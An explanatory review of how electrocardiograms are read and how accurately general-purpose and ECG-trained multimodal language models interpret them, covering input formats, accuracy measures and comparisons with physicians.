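# Large language models for electrocardiogram interpretation: accuracy, reasoning failures and the case for transparent rationales

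## What does reading an ECG involve, and how does a language model receive one?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Electrodes on the skin pick up small voltages that change with every heartbeat, and a machine draws them as lines on a grid. Clinicians use the ECG to find abnormal rhythms, delays in the heart's conduction system, heart attacks, and the effects of drugs or abnormal levels of salts in the blood. The test is quick, painless and cheap. Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007), in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram Part I*, call it the most commonly performed diagnostic procedure for the heart and circulation.

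Reading an ECG takes training, and computers have helped with it for decades. The newest tools being tried are multimodal language models, which take images or signals as well as text and answer in text. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, have had no special training on ECGs, while ECG-specialised models have been trained further on ECGs paired with text. *Teaching multimodal LLMs to comprehend 12-lead electrocardiographic images* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes one specialised model, PULSE, which was trained on more than a million such pairs. Both kinds of model can return a diagnosis with a rationale, which is a written explanation of the answer. Whether the rationale is good depends on what a correct reading consists of and how much of the tracing reaches the model.

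### What the tracing records

A lead is a pair of electrodes, or one electrode compared with a combination of others, and the trace they produce. The standard ECG has twelve leads, which record the same heartbeats from different directions. Six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) record electrical forces in the frontal plane, which divides the front of the body from the back, and six chest leads (V1 to V6) record them in a horizontal slice through the chest. The classical model represents the heart's electrical activity at any instant as a single arrow, and the voltage in a lead depends on how far that arrow points along the lead's direction. The leads that show a change therefore help locate the problem. A change in leads II, III and aVF suggests a problem in the lower wall of the heart, and a change in the first few chest leads suggests one at the front.

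Heart muscle cells at rest hold a negative voltage. When a cell activates, its voltage rises (depolarisation), then returns to its resting level (repolarisation). The P wave shows the depolarisation of the atria, the two upper chambers. The QRS complex, usually the tallest and sharpest part of the beat, shows the depolarisation of the ventricles, the two lower chambers that pump blood out of the heart. The T wave shows the rapid repolarisation of the ventricles.

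The ST segment lies between the QRS complex and the T wave and is normally almost flat. Rautaharju, Surawicz and Gettes (2009) explain in *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram Part IV* that this is because all the ventricular cells are at about the same voltage during this phase, so the electrodes record little difference. When part of the muscle is short of blood (ischaemia), current flows between the injured and healthy zones and the segment moves up or down.

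Three intervals carry much of the diagnostic weight.

| Interval | Where it starts and ends | What it reflects | Usual adult limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR interval | Start of P wave to start of QRS complex | Conduction from atria to ventricles | 120 to 200 ms |
| QRS duration | Start to end of QRS complex | Spread of activation through the ventricles | Up to 110 ms |
| QT interval, corrected for heart rate (QTc) | Start of QRS complex to end of T wave | Activation and recovery of the ventricles | Prolonged above 450 ms in men and from 460 ms in women |

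The limits are conventions, and sources differ on them. *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram Part III* (Surawicz, Childers and colleagues, 2009) treats a QRS duration above 110 ms as abnormal but requires at least 120 ms for a complete bundle branch block, a failure of one of the two main conduction pathways in the ventricles. *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Namjouyan, Sejdić and colleagues, 2025) counts anything up to 120 ms as normal. A QRS of 115 ms is therefore abnormal only by the first standard, so anyone testing a language model has to choose between them.

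The QT interval has a further complication. It shortens as the heart speeds up, so clinicians correct it for rate, most often with a formula that Bazett derived in 1920 from 39 young people:

$$\text{QTc} = \frac{\text{QT}}{\sqrt{\text{RR}}}$$

Here RR is the time between beats in seconds. At 100 beats a minute, RR is 0.6 seconds, and Bazett's formula corrects a QT of 360 ms to about 465 ms, which is prolonged in either sex. Fridericia's formula, also from 1920, uses the cube root of RR and gives about 427 ms, which is normal. Bazett's formula is still widely used, but Rautaharju and colleagues warn that both formulas can be substantially wrong at high heart rates and recommend linear regression formulas instead.

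### The order of a systematic reading

Clinicians learn to read in a fixed order so that a striking abnormality does not distract them from a quieter one. They first confirm that the tracing belongs to the right patient, check the paper speed and voltage scale, and look for interference. The order after that varies a little between teachers, but a common one is this:

1. Rate. On a regular tracing at the usual paper speed, the reader counts the large squares between two beats and divides 300 by that number. For an irregular rhythm, the reader counts the beats in ten seconds and multiplies by six.
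2. Rhythm. In normal sinus rhythm, an upright P wave in leads I and II precedes every QRS complex at a steady rate. In atrial fibrillation the P waves are missing and the beats come irregularly.
3. Conduction. The PR interval and the QRS duration show whether impulses are travelling at normal speed.
4. Axis. This is the average direction of ventricular depolarisation, which the reader estimates from the limb leads. The normal adult range is −30° to 90°.
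5. Chamber size. Thickened muscle tends to produce taller waves. *ECG changes and their utility in adult Vietnamese patients with non-severe dengue* (2026) applies one conventional rule for the left ventricle: the depth of the S wave in V1 or V2 plus the height of the R wave in V5 or V6 comes to more than 35 mm.
6. Ischaemia. The reader checks the ST segments and T waves for shifts that appear in neighbouring leads, often with opposite shifts in the leads facing the other way.
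7. QT interval. The hard part is deciding where the T wave ends, and the answer can differ between leads by 50 ms in a healthy person.

Namjouyan and colleagues add a comparison with the patient's earlier tracings, because a new abnormality can require a very different response from an old one.

To measure the PR interval, for example, a reader counts the grid squares between the start of the P wave and the start of the QRS complex. ECG paper has a grid of 1 mm squares, and at 25 mm per second, the usual speed in many countries, each square represents 40 ms. Six squares therefore give a PR interval of 6 × 40 = 240 ms. This is above the 200 ms limit, so the diagnosis is first-degree atrioventricular (AV) block, in which every impulse still travels from the atria to the ventricles, but slowly.

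Some hospitals run the paper at 50 mm per second. The same small square then lasts 20 ms, and the same six squares make 120 ms, at the bottom of the normal range. A reader who overlooked the speed would double every interval and halve the heart rate. *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues, 2026) used tracings from a Göttingen hospital that prints at 50 mm per second, and stated the speed in its instructions to the models.

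Small errors matter too. At the slower speed, misplacing the start of a wave by one small square turns a normal PR interval of 180 ms into an abnormal 220 ms. QRS durations of 110 ms and 120 ms differ by a quarter of a square.

### Findings, diagnoses and the patient

The worked example contains two separate tasks. The first, perception, is to correctly recognise a finding, which is a single observable feature of the tracing, such as a prolonged PR interval. The second, deduction, is to correctly apply medical knowledge to the stated findings. This connects them to a diagnosis through a diagnostic criterion, a rule stating which findings or measured values the diagnosis requires.

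A reader can measure the tracing incorrectly or misinterpret a correct measurement. Someone who counts four small squares instead of six for the PR interval will reason correctly from the wrong number and conclude that conduction is normal. Someone else may correctly measure 240 ms but call it normal because they have the limit wrong. Both miss first-degree AV block, which requires only one finding, but other diagnoses require several at once. For complete left bundle branch block, the criteria of Surawicz and colleagues include a QRS of at least 120 ms, broad notched or slurred R waves in leads I, aVL, V5 and V6, and no small initial downward wave in I, V5 and V6.

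The third task is to take the patient's circumstances into account. The same PR interval of 240 ms may be harmless in a fit person at rest, an expected effect in someone taking a beta-blocker, or a warning sign in someone with acute rheumatic fever.

Whether a measurement counts as abnormal can also depend on the patient's age and sex. In leads V2 and V3, the threshold for abnormal ST elevation is 0.2 mV in men of 40 and over, 0.25 mV in younger men and 0.15 mV in women. Soubh and colleagues had removed patient details from their images, so they used a single threshold of 2 mm (0.2 mV) for everyone in those leads, and a single QTc limit of 450 ms. Even after ST elevation is identified, its cause can be unclear. Rautaharju and colleagues list a normal variant, ischaemia and inflammation of the sac around the heart among the main causes, and say that telling them apart is often difficult in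 practice.

Researchers who test language models have adopted much the same division. In *OpenTSLM* (2026), which introduces a family of models for medical signals, cardiologists graded written rationales on whether the model identified the relevant features, connected them properly to its answer, and took account of the patient. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) divides the first two tasks more finely. The model must identify which criterion applies, whether the finding is present, where it is, and what follows from it. Locating the finding tests grounding, which means tying a stated finding to the leads, beats and measured values that show it. A model can be right half the time by guessing whether the QRS is prolonged, but it is less likely to guess the correct leads and the number of milliseconds as well.

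### Three ways to give a model an ECG

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it converts into lists of numbers. An ECG is a set of voltages measured over time, so someone has to convert it into a form the model can take. The three main ways to do this each lose some of the information in the ECG.

The simplest way to give a language model an ECG is as a picture. Many clinics hold ECGs only as printouts or scans, which is the main reason Liu and colleagues give for working with images. The public chat products also accept images without further preparation. An image encoder, a neural network that turns a picture into numbers, passes them to the language model.

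Measuring an ECG is harder from an image. The Göttingen machine sampled each lead 500 times a second, but an image shows those samples as a line, and the model has to recover times and voltages from pixels. If a system shrinks a ten-second strip to 1,000 pixels across, each pixel covers 10 ms, and the difference between a QRS of 110 ms and one of 120 ms is a single pixel. The common page layout of three rows and four columns also leaves only about two and a half seconds per lead, although many printouts add a longer strip for judging rhythm.

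ECG printouts also often include the machine's own measurements in the margin, and Liu and colleagues observed that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, relied on them. In one case it used the printed number of degrees to report a left axis deviation, without analysing the waveforms. A test that leaves such text on the page may measure a model's ability to read text instead of waveforms. Soubh and colleagues erased the text, leaving only the grid and the tracings.

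The second way is to write the voltages out as text. This can keep the values at any chosen precision, but the text is too long to be practical. According to *OpenTSLM*, ten seconds of a twelve-lead ECG take about 80,000 tokens, and training on a single such example needed more than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory. Some of the small models in that study could process only 32,000 tokens at once. Language models have also had little training in finding wave shapes in lists of numbers. Four small open models that received the numbers without extra training scored zero on the ECG questions. When models failed with this format, they usually repeated the input or started counting instead of answering.

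Han, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Signal, Image, or Symbolic*, compressed the text with ECG-Byte, a method that replaces each voltage with one of 26 letters and then merges frequent runs of letters into single tokens. This loses small differences in voltage. If a recording spans 3 mV from its lowest point to its highest, each letter covers about 0.12 mV, which is more than the 0.1 mV shift that counts as abnormal ST elevation in most leads. Han and colleagues also rescaled every ECG to run from 0 to 1, which discards the absolute voltage needed for rules such as the 35 mm sum for a thickened ventricle.

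The third way is a learned signal encoder, a network that condenses the raw samples into a form the language model can use. This avoids both pixels and long columns of digits, but it requires the original digital recording, which a clinic with only paper ECGs does not have. The information the encoder keeps also depends on what it was trained to do. In the setup of Han and colleagues, the signal encoders compressed the entire ECG into one token. *OpenTSLM* keeps more of the sequence, but its encoder also expects rescaled input, so the researchers add the original mean and standard deviation as text. They acknowledge that this may not be the best way to preserve scale.

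It is not settled which of the three formats loses the least information. Han and colleagues compared them using small language models. Across datasets and scoring measures, compressed text had nine statistically significant wins, a signal encoder had four and images had two. The advantage of compressed text depended on the length allowed. When they cut the total from 1,024 tokens to 512, much of the tracing no longer fitted, and the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 11.1% to 2.5%. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of their model that differed only in the encoder, and the image version beat the signal version, most clearly on datasets absent from training. However, their signal encoder started from random weights, while designs like theirs normally start from an image encoder already trained at length on other pictures, so some of the gap may come from that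 prior training.

Han and colleagues also added light noise to the ECGs, found that scores barely changed, and inferred that the language model made little use of the signal. That may be true, but light noise should not change a cardiologist's reading either. Swapping in another patient's tracing would have been a stronger test.

### Programs that read ECGs without a language model

Most ECG machines already print an interpretation. The traditional software filters the signal, finds the heartbeats, builds an average beat for each lead, marks where each wave starts and ends, and measures the intervals and wave heights. It then applies rules written from experience or a statistical formula. In a rule-based program, a PR interval above 200 ms triggers the statement "first-degree AV block", and an engineer can trace it back to the measurement and the rule. The measurement may still be wrong.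 Kligfield and colleagues note that different manufacturers' systems can measure the same tracing differently enough to change the diagnosis, and they insist that a physician check the output.

Label-only classifiers, by contrast, are neural networks that learn from large collections of labelled ECGs and return a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list. Oh and colleagues write that the accuracy of these classifiers on classification tasks is comparable to that of cardiologists, and occasionally better. Some also detect things no clinician can read from the tracing, such as a high risk of atrial fibrillation in the near future from an ECG that looks normal. But a classifier cannot answer questions outside its list, and it gives a probability without evidence the clinician can check.

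Developers can also combine neural networks with explicit rules. Oh and colleagues built their benchmark's answer key by using a neural network to mark the waves, then applying rules that turn measurements into findings and findings into 17 diagnoses.

A multimodal language model takes questions and answers them in ordinary language, so it can name a diagnosis, describe the waves and discuss the patient in one answer. Han and colleagues present this flexibility as the main reason to prefer such models to classifiers. The drawback is that a language model can report a long PR interval without having measured anything, whereas the rule-based program's report comes from a measurement.

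### Counting right and wrong answers

Studies of these systems report several measures of accuracy, and the choice matters because most abnormalities are uncommon. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test correctly clears. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

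The Göttingen set shows why balanced accuracy is useful. Of its 70 ECGs, 9 had first-degree AV block. A program that always answered "no" would be right on 61 of 70, an accuracy of 87%. Its sensitivity would be 0% and its specificity 100%, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as chance. A model that found 3 of the 9 blocks and raised 6 false alarms would have a lower plain accuracy, 83%, but a higher balanced accuracy, about 62%, because it detected some of the blocks. Soubh and colleagues include a program that always gives the most common answer as a baseline for this reason. When a question has more than two possible answers, balanced accuracy is the average of the sensitivities for each answer, so chance on a four-way question is 25%.

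With nine positive cases, one more correct detection raises sensitivity by 11 percentage points, so a small difference between models on such a question is weak evidence that one is better.

Two other measures that appear often are the F1 score and the area under the curve (AUC). The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, and falls towards zero when a model misses most cases or raises mostly false alarms. The imaginary model above would have an F1 score of 33%. The AUC applies to systems that output a probability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so a value of 50% is again no better than guessing.

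## How accurately do general-purpose models read real ECGs?

The general-purpose models that researchers have tested on real hospital ECGs read them poorly. None of those is among today's leading models, so it is unknown how accurately the newest models would read ECGs.

The most detailed evidence comes from Göttingen, where Soubh and colleagues collected the ECGs of 70 consecutive patients admitted to a heart rhythm ward in the first half of June 2025. Taking consecutive patients kept the researchers from choosing only clear-cut examples. In July and August they showed each ECG to six models: ChatGPT-5, ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Two physicians independently read every ECG, measured the intervals by hand, and discussed their disagreements to produce the reference answers. They had agreed on 97.3% of the answers before discussion.

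The instructions told the models to go through the tracing lead by lead and then answer nine questions. The first was whether the rhythm was sinus rhythm, atrial fibrillation, paced or other. The rest covered first-degree AV block, conduction block in the ventricles, the type of that block, a QTc above 450 ms, early beats from the atria, early beats from the ventricles, ST shifts suggesting ischaemia, and an abnormal axis.

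ChatGPT-5 was the most accurate model, with 493 of 630 answers right (78.3%), and ChatGPT-4 was the least accurate, with 69.5%. A program that always gave the most common answer to each question would have got 497 right, four more than ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5's balanced accuracy was 61.8%. Claude Opus 4.1, which came second on plain accuracy, had the lowest balanced accuracy at 50.1%, about what guessing achieves on a yes-or-no question.

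The counts of abnormalities found are more informative than either percentage.

| Finding | ECGs that had it | Found by ChatGPT-5 | Most found by any of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 9 | 0 | 1 (Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4) |
| First-degree AV block | 9 | 0 | 2 (ChatGPT-4, with 4 false alarms) |
| Conduction block in the ventricles | 25 | 15 | 21 (ChatGPT-4, with 41 false alarms) |
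| Prolonged QTc | 22 | 5 | 10 (ChatGPT-4, with 11 false alarms) |
| Early atrial beats | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Early ventricular beats | 10 | 1 | 1 (ChatGPT-5) |
| ST shift suggesting ischaemia | 14 | 2 | 3 (Gemini 2.5, with 13 false alarms) |
| Abnormal axis | 12 | 8 | 8 (ChatGPT-5, with 14 false alarms) |

Excluding atrial fibrillation, ChatGPT-5 found 31 of the 95 abnormalities in the table and raised 30 false alarms, so about half of the abnormalities it reported were real. Its median wait before an answer began was more than four and a half minutes, compared with three seconds for Copilot.

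The failure on atrial fibrillation is the hardest to excuse, because recognising it needs no fine measurement.

Plain accuracy is misleading for the ST question because 56 of the 70 ECGs had no significant ST shift, so answering "no" every time scores 80%. Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4 did this, missing all 14 patients with possible ischaemia, and their balanced accuracy was 50%. Gemini 2.5 found three of the 14, more than any other model, but its 13 false alarms reduced its plain accuracy to 65.7%. It flagged 16 ECGs in all, and flagging 16 of the 70 at random would also find about three of the 14 on average.

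### How far the Göttingen result reaches

Seventy ECGs are too few to rank the models. Soubh and colleagues calculate that the study could reliably detect only differences of 22 percentage points or more in overall accuracy, and the six models were all within nine points of each other. The sample is still large enough to show that detection was poor. When a model finds none of nine cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from zero to about 30%, so even at the upper limit it would miss most cases.

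The patients came from a single specialist ward, where rhythm and conduction problems are more common than in an emergency department or a general clinic. None of them had ventricular tachycardia or advanced AV block, so the study did not test those emergencies. The researchers used one prompt with no worked examples or follow-up questions, and better prompting might have raised the scores.

Another limit is that the researchers used public chat websites, which don't show the exact version of the model. A company can change that model without telling anyone. A similar problem led the team to discard its results for a seventh model, Grok-4, which it had tested through Perplexity. Perplexity had disclosed that a bug sent some of the queries to ChatGPT-4.

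The paper speed was 50 mm per second, and a model that didn't account for it would double every interval. That mistake alone can't explain ChatGPT-4's results. It would turn a normal QRS of 90 ms into 180 ms, which could account for the 41 false alarms for conduction block. But it would also turn a normal PR interval of 160 ms into 320 ms, and ChatGPT-4 reported first-degree AV block in only six of the 70 ECGs. The unfamiliar look of the stretched tracings may still have affected the models in some less direct way.

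### Sorting normal from abnormal

A larger test at the usual speed produced no better results. In *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification*, Ahammad, Abbott and Dorraki (2026) gave GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a simpler task. They plotted 1,488 recordings from a hospital in Shandong, about half of them normal, as images and asked each model only whether the ECG was normal or abnormal and how confident it was. They ran the test three times, with and without the background grid. The AUC stayed between 51% and 53% for every model, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

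GPT-5.2 called 83% of the abnormal ECGs abnormal when the grid was present. That sensitivity isn't useful, because its precision was just under 50%, which implies that it also called about 83% of the normal ECGs abnormal. Most of the models tested in Göttingen leaned the other way and answered "no" to nearly everything. Whether a model tends to answer "normal" or "abnormal" seems to depend more on the model and the question than on the tracing.

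The images held enough information to separate most normal ECGs from most abnormal ones, so they do not explain the language models' errors. Ahammad and colleagues had shrunk the images until each pixel covered more than 15 ms, but the ordinary image classifiers they trained on about 11,900 other ECGs from the same hospital still reached an AUC of 92% to 94% on the same test images. On PTB-XL, a separate German collection, the classifiers reached about 85%.

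The comparison slightly favors the classifiers, which had learned from thousands of examples where this hospital draws the line between normal and abnormal, while the language models had to guess. But the AUC doesn't depend on where that line falls, so a language model that could see the gross abnormalities would have ranked those ECGs above the rest and scored well over 50%.

### Asking the same question five times

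*Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* (2026) reports a March 2026 test of whether models give the same answer each time they read the same ECG, which average scores don't measure. Researchers in Germany and Switzerland showed 13 ECGs to five models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-5.3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Grok 4.1. They repeated each reading five times, using a new conversation every time.

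On six multiple-choice questions, the models scored from 52.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 64.9% (ERNIE 5.0). Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 75.6%. The models did worst on the ST segment and T wave, where they got between 20.0% and 41.5% right. They did best at telling a narrow QRS from a wide one, where ChatGPT-5.3 scored 90.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 87.7%. Those were the only two scores in the study higher than always choosing the most common answer would have achieved. Students can work out heart rate by counting squares on the ECG, but ChatGPT-5.3 was off by an average of 14.8 beats a minute and Grok 4.1 by 46.7.

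The researchers measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa (κ), which compares how often repeated answers agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If a model answers "regular" 90% of the time and "irregular" 10% of the time, whatever ECG it receives, two of its answers will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Despite this high agreement, κ is zero because the tracing has no influence on the answer.

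ERNIE 5.0 had the highest accuracy, but its average κ was only 0.03, meaning that its repeated answers to the same ECG agreed hardly more often than its answers to different ECGs would have. It therefore probably ranked first because it favoured common answers, and made little use of the tracings. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest accuracy but the highest κ, 0.73. It responded consistently to something in each image but often drew the wrong conclusion. The researchers suggest repeating the question and taking a majority vote as one safeguard, but this would not help when a model consistently makes the same error.

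With 13 independent ECGs, each score is uncertain by about 24 percentage points either way, so the models' ranking means little. The reference answers are also weaker than Göttingen's. They came from earlier clinical readings that the researchers reviewed themselves, and none of the researchers lists a cardiology department as an affiliation. The finding that a model's consistency need not match its accuracy is more secure than any individual score.

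### Why teaching cases give higher scores

Some studies report much better results. Kamalanathan (2026), in *How well do large language models interpret ECGs?*, tested three models on 70 ECGs from the textbook series *Podrid's Real World ECGs*. Two reviewers, who did not know which model had written each reading, scored the readings against the textbook diagnosis on a scale from 1 to 7. Gemini averaged 6.09, ChatGPT-4o 6.04 and Claude 5.41, and the differences were not statistically significant. All three were weakest on axis and bundle branch block.

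Agreement was closer still in *Pilot Study Comparing Emergency Physician and Artificial Intelligence-supported Interpretations of Electrocardiograms* (Gün, 2026). ChatGPT-4 and an experienced emergency physician agreed fully on 18 of 20 ECGs, including all six heart attacks. In Göttingen, a model from the same family detected one of 14 ischaemic ST shifts.

The choice of cases explains much of the difference. Gün took the 20 ECGs from two educational websites and chose images with clearly visible diagnostic features. Teaching examples usually show one striking abnormality, whereas a ward patient may have several at once, some of them borderline. In Göttingen, every model's accuracy fell as the tracings got harder, and ChatGPT-5 got 60.6% of answers right on the 18 ECGs the physicians had rated most difficult.

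All of Gün's ECGs were also abnormal, so the test could not measure how often a model finds disease in healthy patients. The images were public, so the model may have been trained on them or on pages discussing them. Nobody has shown that it was, but a test on unpublished hospital records largely avoids the problem.

Scoring also affects the results, because a scale from 1 to 7 gives credit for a partly correct reading, while Göttingen marked each answer right or wrong. Gün's reference reader was a single physician. The paper is also inconsistent about one of the two disagreements, which involved a dangerous rhythm called torsades de pointes. According to the summary, ChatGPT-4 recognised it, but in the detailed results the model called it a different kind of ventricular tachycardia. In both accounts the model left out magnesium, the standard first treatment.

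The earliest tests show how much the question format can raise a model's score. In October 2023, Zhu, Mou and colleagues tested the first version of ChatGPT that could take images (*Multimodal ChatGPT-4V for Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, 2024). They asked it 62 multiple-choice questions from medical exams and practice banks, three times each. The model was right at least once on 83.9% of the questions and all three times on 53.2%. Guessing can inflate the first figure. If each question had four options, a model guessing at random would be right at least once in three tries on 58% of them.

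Nearly half of the questions asked about treatment, where the patient's history can point to the answer. To test ECG reading alone, Zhu and colleagues took 19 diagnostic questions that needed no clinical history and removed the answer options. The model then gave the right diagnosis in 7 of 57 attempts (12%), compared with about 71% of attempts at diagnostic questions with the options present.

Tests from the same period that used patients' ECGs found much lower accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* lists several, including a study by Bocz and colleagues in which GPT-4 read 31% of 130 clinical ECGs correctly and Gemini read 26% correctly. When Engelstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose among several diagnoses, it was right 41% of the time.

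The Sydney hospital that produced the textbook study of 70 teaching cases has since produced a benchmark of 599 cases. A speaker from the hospital presented it, under the title *Multimodal large language models demonstrate consistently low accuracy for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation* (2026), at the European Society of Cardiology's congress on 29 August 2026. The low accuracy reported in the title contrasts with the results on the teaching cases. The congress listing doesn't include model names or scores, so the presentation supports the general finding without showing how low the accuracy was.

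### How well physicians do

Physicians also misread many ECGs. *Accuracy of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretations* (Cook, Oh and Pusic, 2020) pooled 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants. According to a summary in NEJM Journal Watch, medical students read 42% of ECGs correctly, residents 56%, practising physicians 69%, and cardiologists and cardiology fellows 75%. Accuracy improved with training, but median accuracy afterwards was still only 67%.

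In *pECGreview*, an assessment of a training website for children's ECGs, 192 paediatric cardiology trainees and faculty submitted 1,460 readings. About 66% were correct, 22% had a minor error and 12% missed or wrongly reported something major. Akalu, Nigatu and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Electrocardiogram Interpretation in Emergency and Critical Care* that emergency residents' accuracy differs between countries and improves during residency.

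ChatGPT-5's 78.3% and the cardiologists' 75% do not show that the two perform equally well. The usual answer to most of the Göttingen questions was "no", so a program could score 79% without looking at an ECG. The pooled figures for physicians come from many different tests, often with harder tasks.

People's scores also vary a lot with the task. *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from a Brazilian set of 827 ECGs on which human readers had only six diagnoses to consider. Medical students had an F1 score of 82%, emergency residents 83% and cardiology residents 86%.

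The fairest comparison tests people and models on the same ECGs. Çamkıran and colleagues did this in 2025 with 107 ECGs, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*. The cardiologists were right on 92.5% and three GPT-based tools on 58% to 63%. In the Göttingen study, the closest figure to a human score is the 97.3% agreement between the two physicians. They also set the reference answers, so this is not an independent test, but it does show that the questions had answers careful readers could agree on.

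### The models tested and the models in use

A search in early December 2026 found no ECG test of GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, the current leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newest general-purpose models it found tested on ECGs were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in an August 2026 study by Gao and colleagues.

General-purpose models read real ECGs poorly. Gao and colleagues tested models on 4,396 ECGs from PTB-XL, which contained 2,569 instances of eleven serious findings, such as atrial fibrillation, complete AV block and ST elevation. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 9.6% of these, GPT-5.4 7.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.1%. Claude and GPT mostly erred by reporting findings that were not there, while Gemini mostly erred by omitting findings.

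Gao and colleagues' results call for some caution because they compared the general-purpose models with a new specialised model of their own. Their list of "urgent" findings also includes old heart attacks and thickened ventricles, which are often not emergencies.

They also compared the models' measurements with values computed from the signal, on a second collection of nearly 80,000 ECGs. GPT-5.4's heart rates were off by 6.45 beats a minute on average and Claude Opus 4.7's by 8.37. For the PR interval, the best general-purpose models were off by 24 to 26 ms. An error of that size doesn't show that the models were measuring the interval, because a program that always answered 160 ms, the middle of the normal range, would be off by at most 40 ms on a normal tracing, and usually by much less.

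Published results lag behind new models. Soubh and colleagues finished testing the general-purpose models in August 2025, and their paper appeared in June 2026. Some researchers also start with old models. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, November 2026) included only one closed commercial model, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. GPT-4o answered 62.4% of 197 ECG questions correctly, slightly behind a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, at 64.5%. Many of those questions tested whether a model would notice a false premise or the wrong type of image, so the scores only partly measure how well the models read ECGs.

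Tests of ordinary vision do cover the current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. None involves an ECG. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the main score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly on four attempts each. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each attempt would get all 16 right only 44% of the time.

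GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 on 93.4%. On the vision questions alone, the stricter scores were 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 69.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the models fail less often on everyday pictures than they did here.

The kinds of error are still relevant to ECGs. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, followed by miscounting. More than half of the miscounts were close to the correct number, but on an ECG, miscounting by one small square can change the diagnosis.

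Longer reasoning helped little on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score rose by 3.1 percentage points on vision tasks, compared with 42.4 on mathematical and symbolic tasks.

Slightly older models solve very few harder visual puzzles. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), whose tasks involve scanning a whole picture or following a path through it, GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%.

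These results don't show how the current models would read an ECG. The models' visual perception is also changing quickly between versions. On Kelly and colleagues' strict vision score, GPT-6 Astra reached 73.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra 90.2%, while Claude Fable rose from 30.5% in version 5.1 to 62.4% in version 5.2. Only testing on ECGs can show whether gains of that size carry over to P waves and ST segments.

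## How much does training on ECGs improve the models?

Training on ECGs greatly raises benchmark scores, but the benefit was smaller and less even in a test on unselected ward ECGs. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B gets about 20% of diagnoses right on one large benchmark. ECG-R1, which researchers made by adding a signal encoder to Qwen3-VL-8B and training it on ECGs, gets about 80%. On the Göttingen ward ECGs, another specialised model, PULSE, was far better than the general-purpose models at recognising rhythms, but its balanced accuracy across all nine questions was only 64.4%, against 61.8% for ChatGPT-5.

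### The datasets behind the models

Most specialised models learn from the same few public collections, and researchers usually test them on held-back parts of those collections. PTB-XL, the German collection, has 21,837 ten-second recordings from 18,885 patients, according to *Reasoning Before Diagnosis* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Its labels support tests of different difficulty, including one with five broad diagnostic classes, one with 23 narrower classes, and others on rhythm and the shape of the waves.

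MIMIC-IV-ECG is a much larger collection from a Boston hospital. It pairs each tracing with the ECG machine's measurements and a short report, which makes it useful for training a model to write ECG reports.

*ECG-QA* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) turns PTB-XL into questions and answers using 70 question templates, which a specialist in emergency and critical care checked. Some ask whether an ECG shows a particular abnormality, some offer two options, some are open questions, and others compare two tracings. The researchers used 16,054 recordings that a cardiologist had validated, and they put no patient's ECGs in both the training and test sets. Always giving the most common answer scores 67.7% on the yes-or-no questions about a single ECG and 23.2% on the open ones. The best model the researchers trained scored 74.6% and 41.0%.

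### Learning from images, signals or both

PULSE learns from ECG images. A small network called a projector converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Training then adjusts the model until it tends to produce the reference answer. Liu and colleagues used software to draw the training images from digital recordings, so they may differ from hospital printouts.

GEM takes both the image and the signal. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ECG-R1* that GEM converts the signal into something resembling image features, then sends both through the same projector. The model is therefore set up to receive the two together. When they gave it only the signal, its diagnosis accuracy fell by 28% relative to its score with both.

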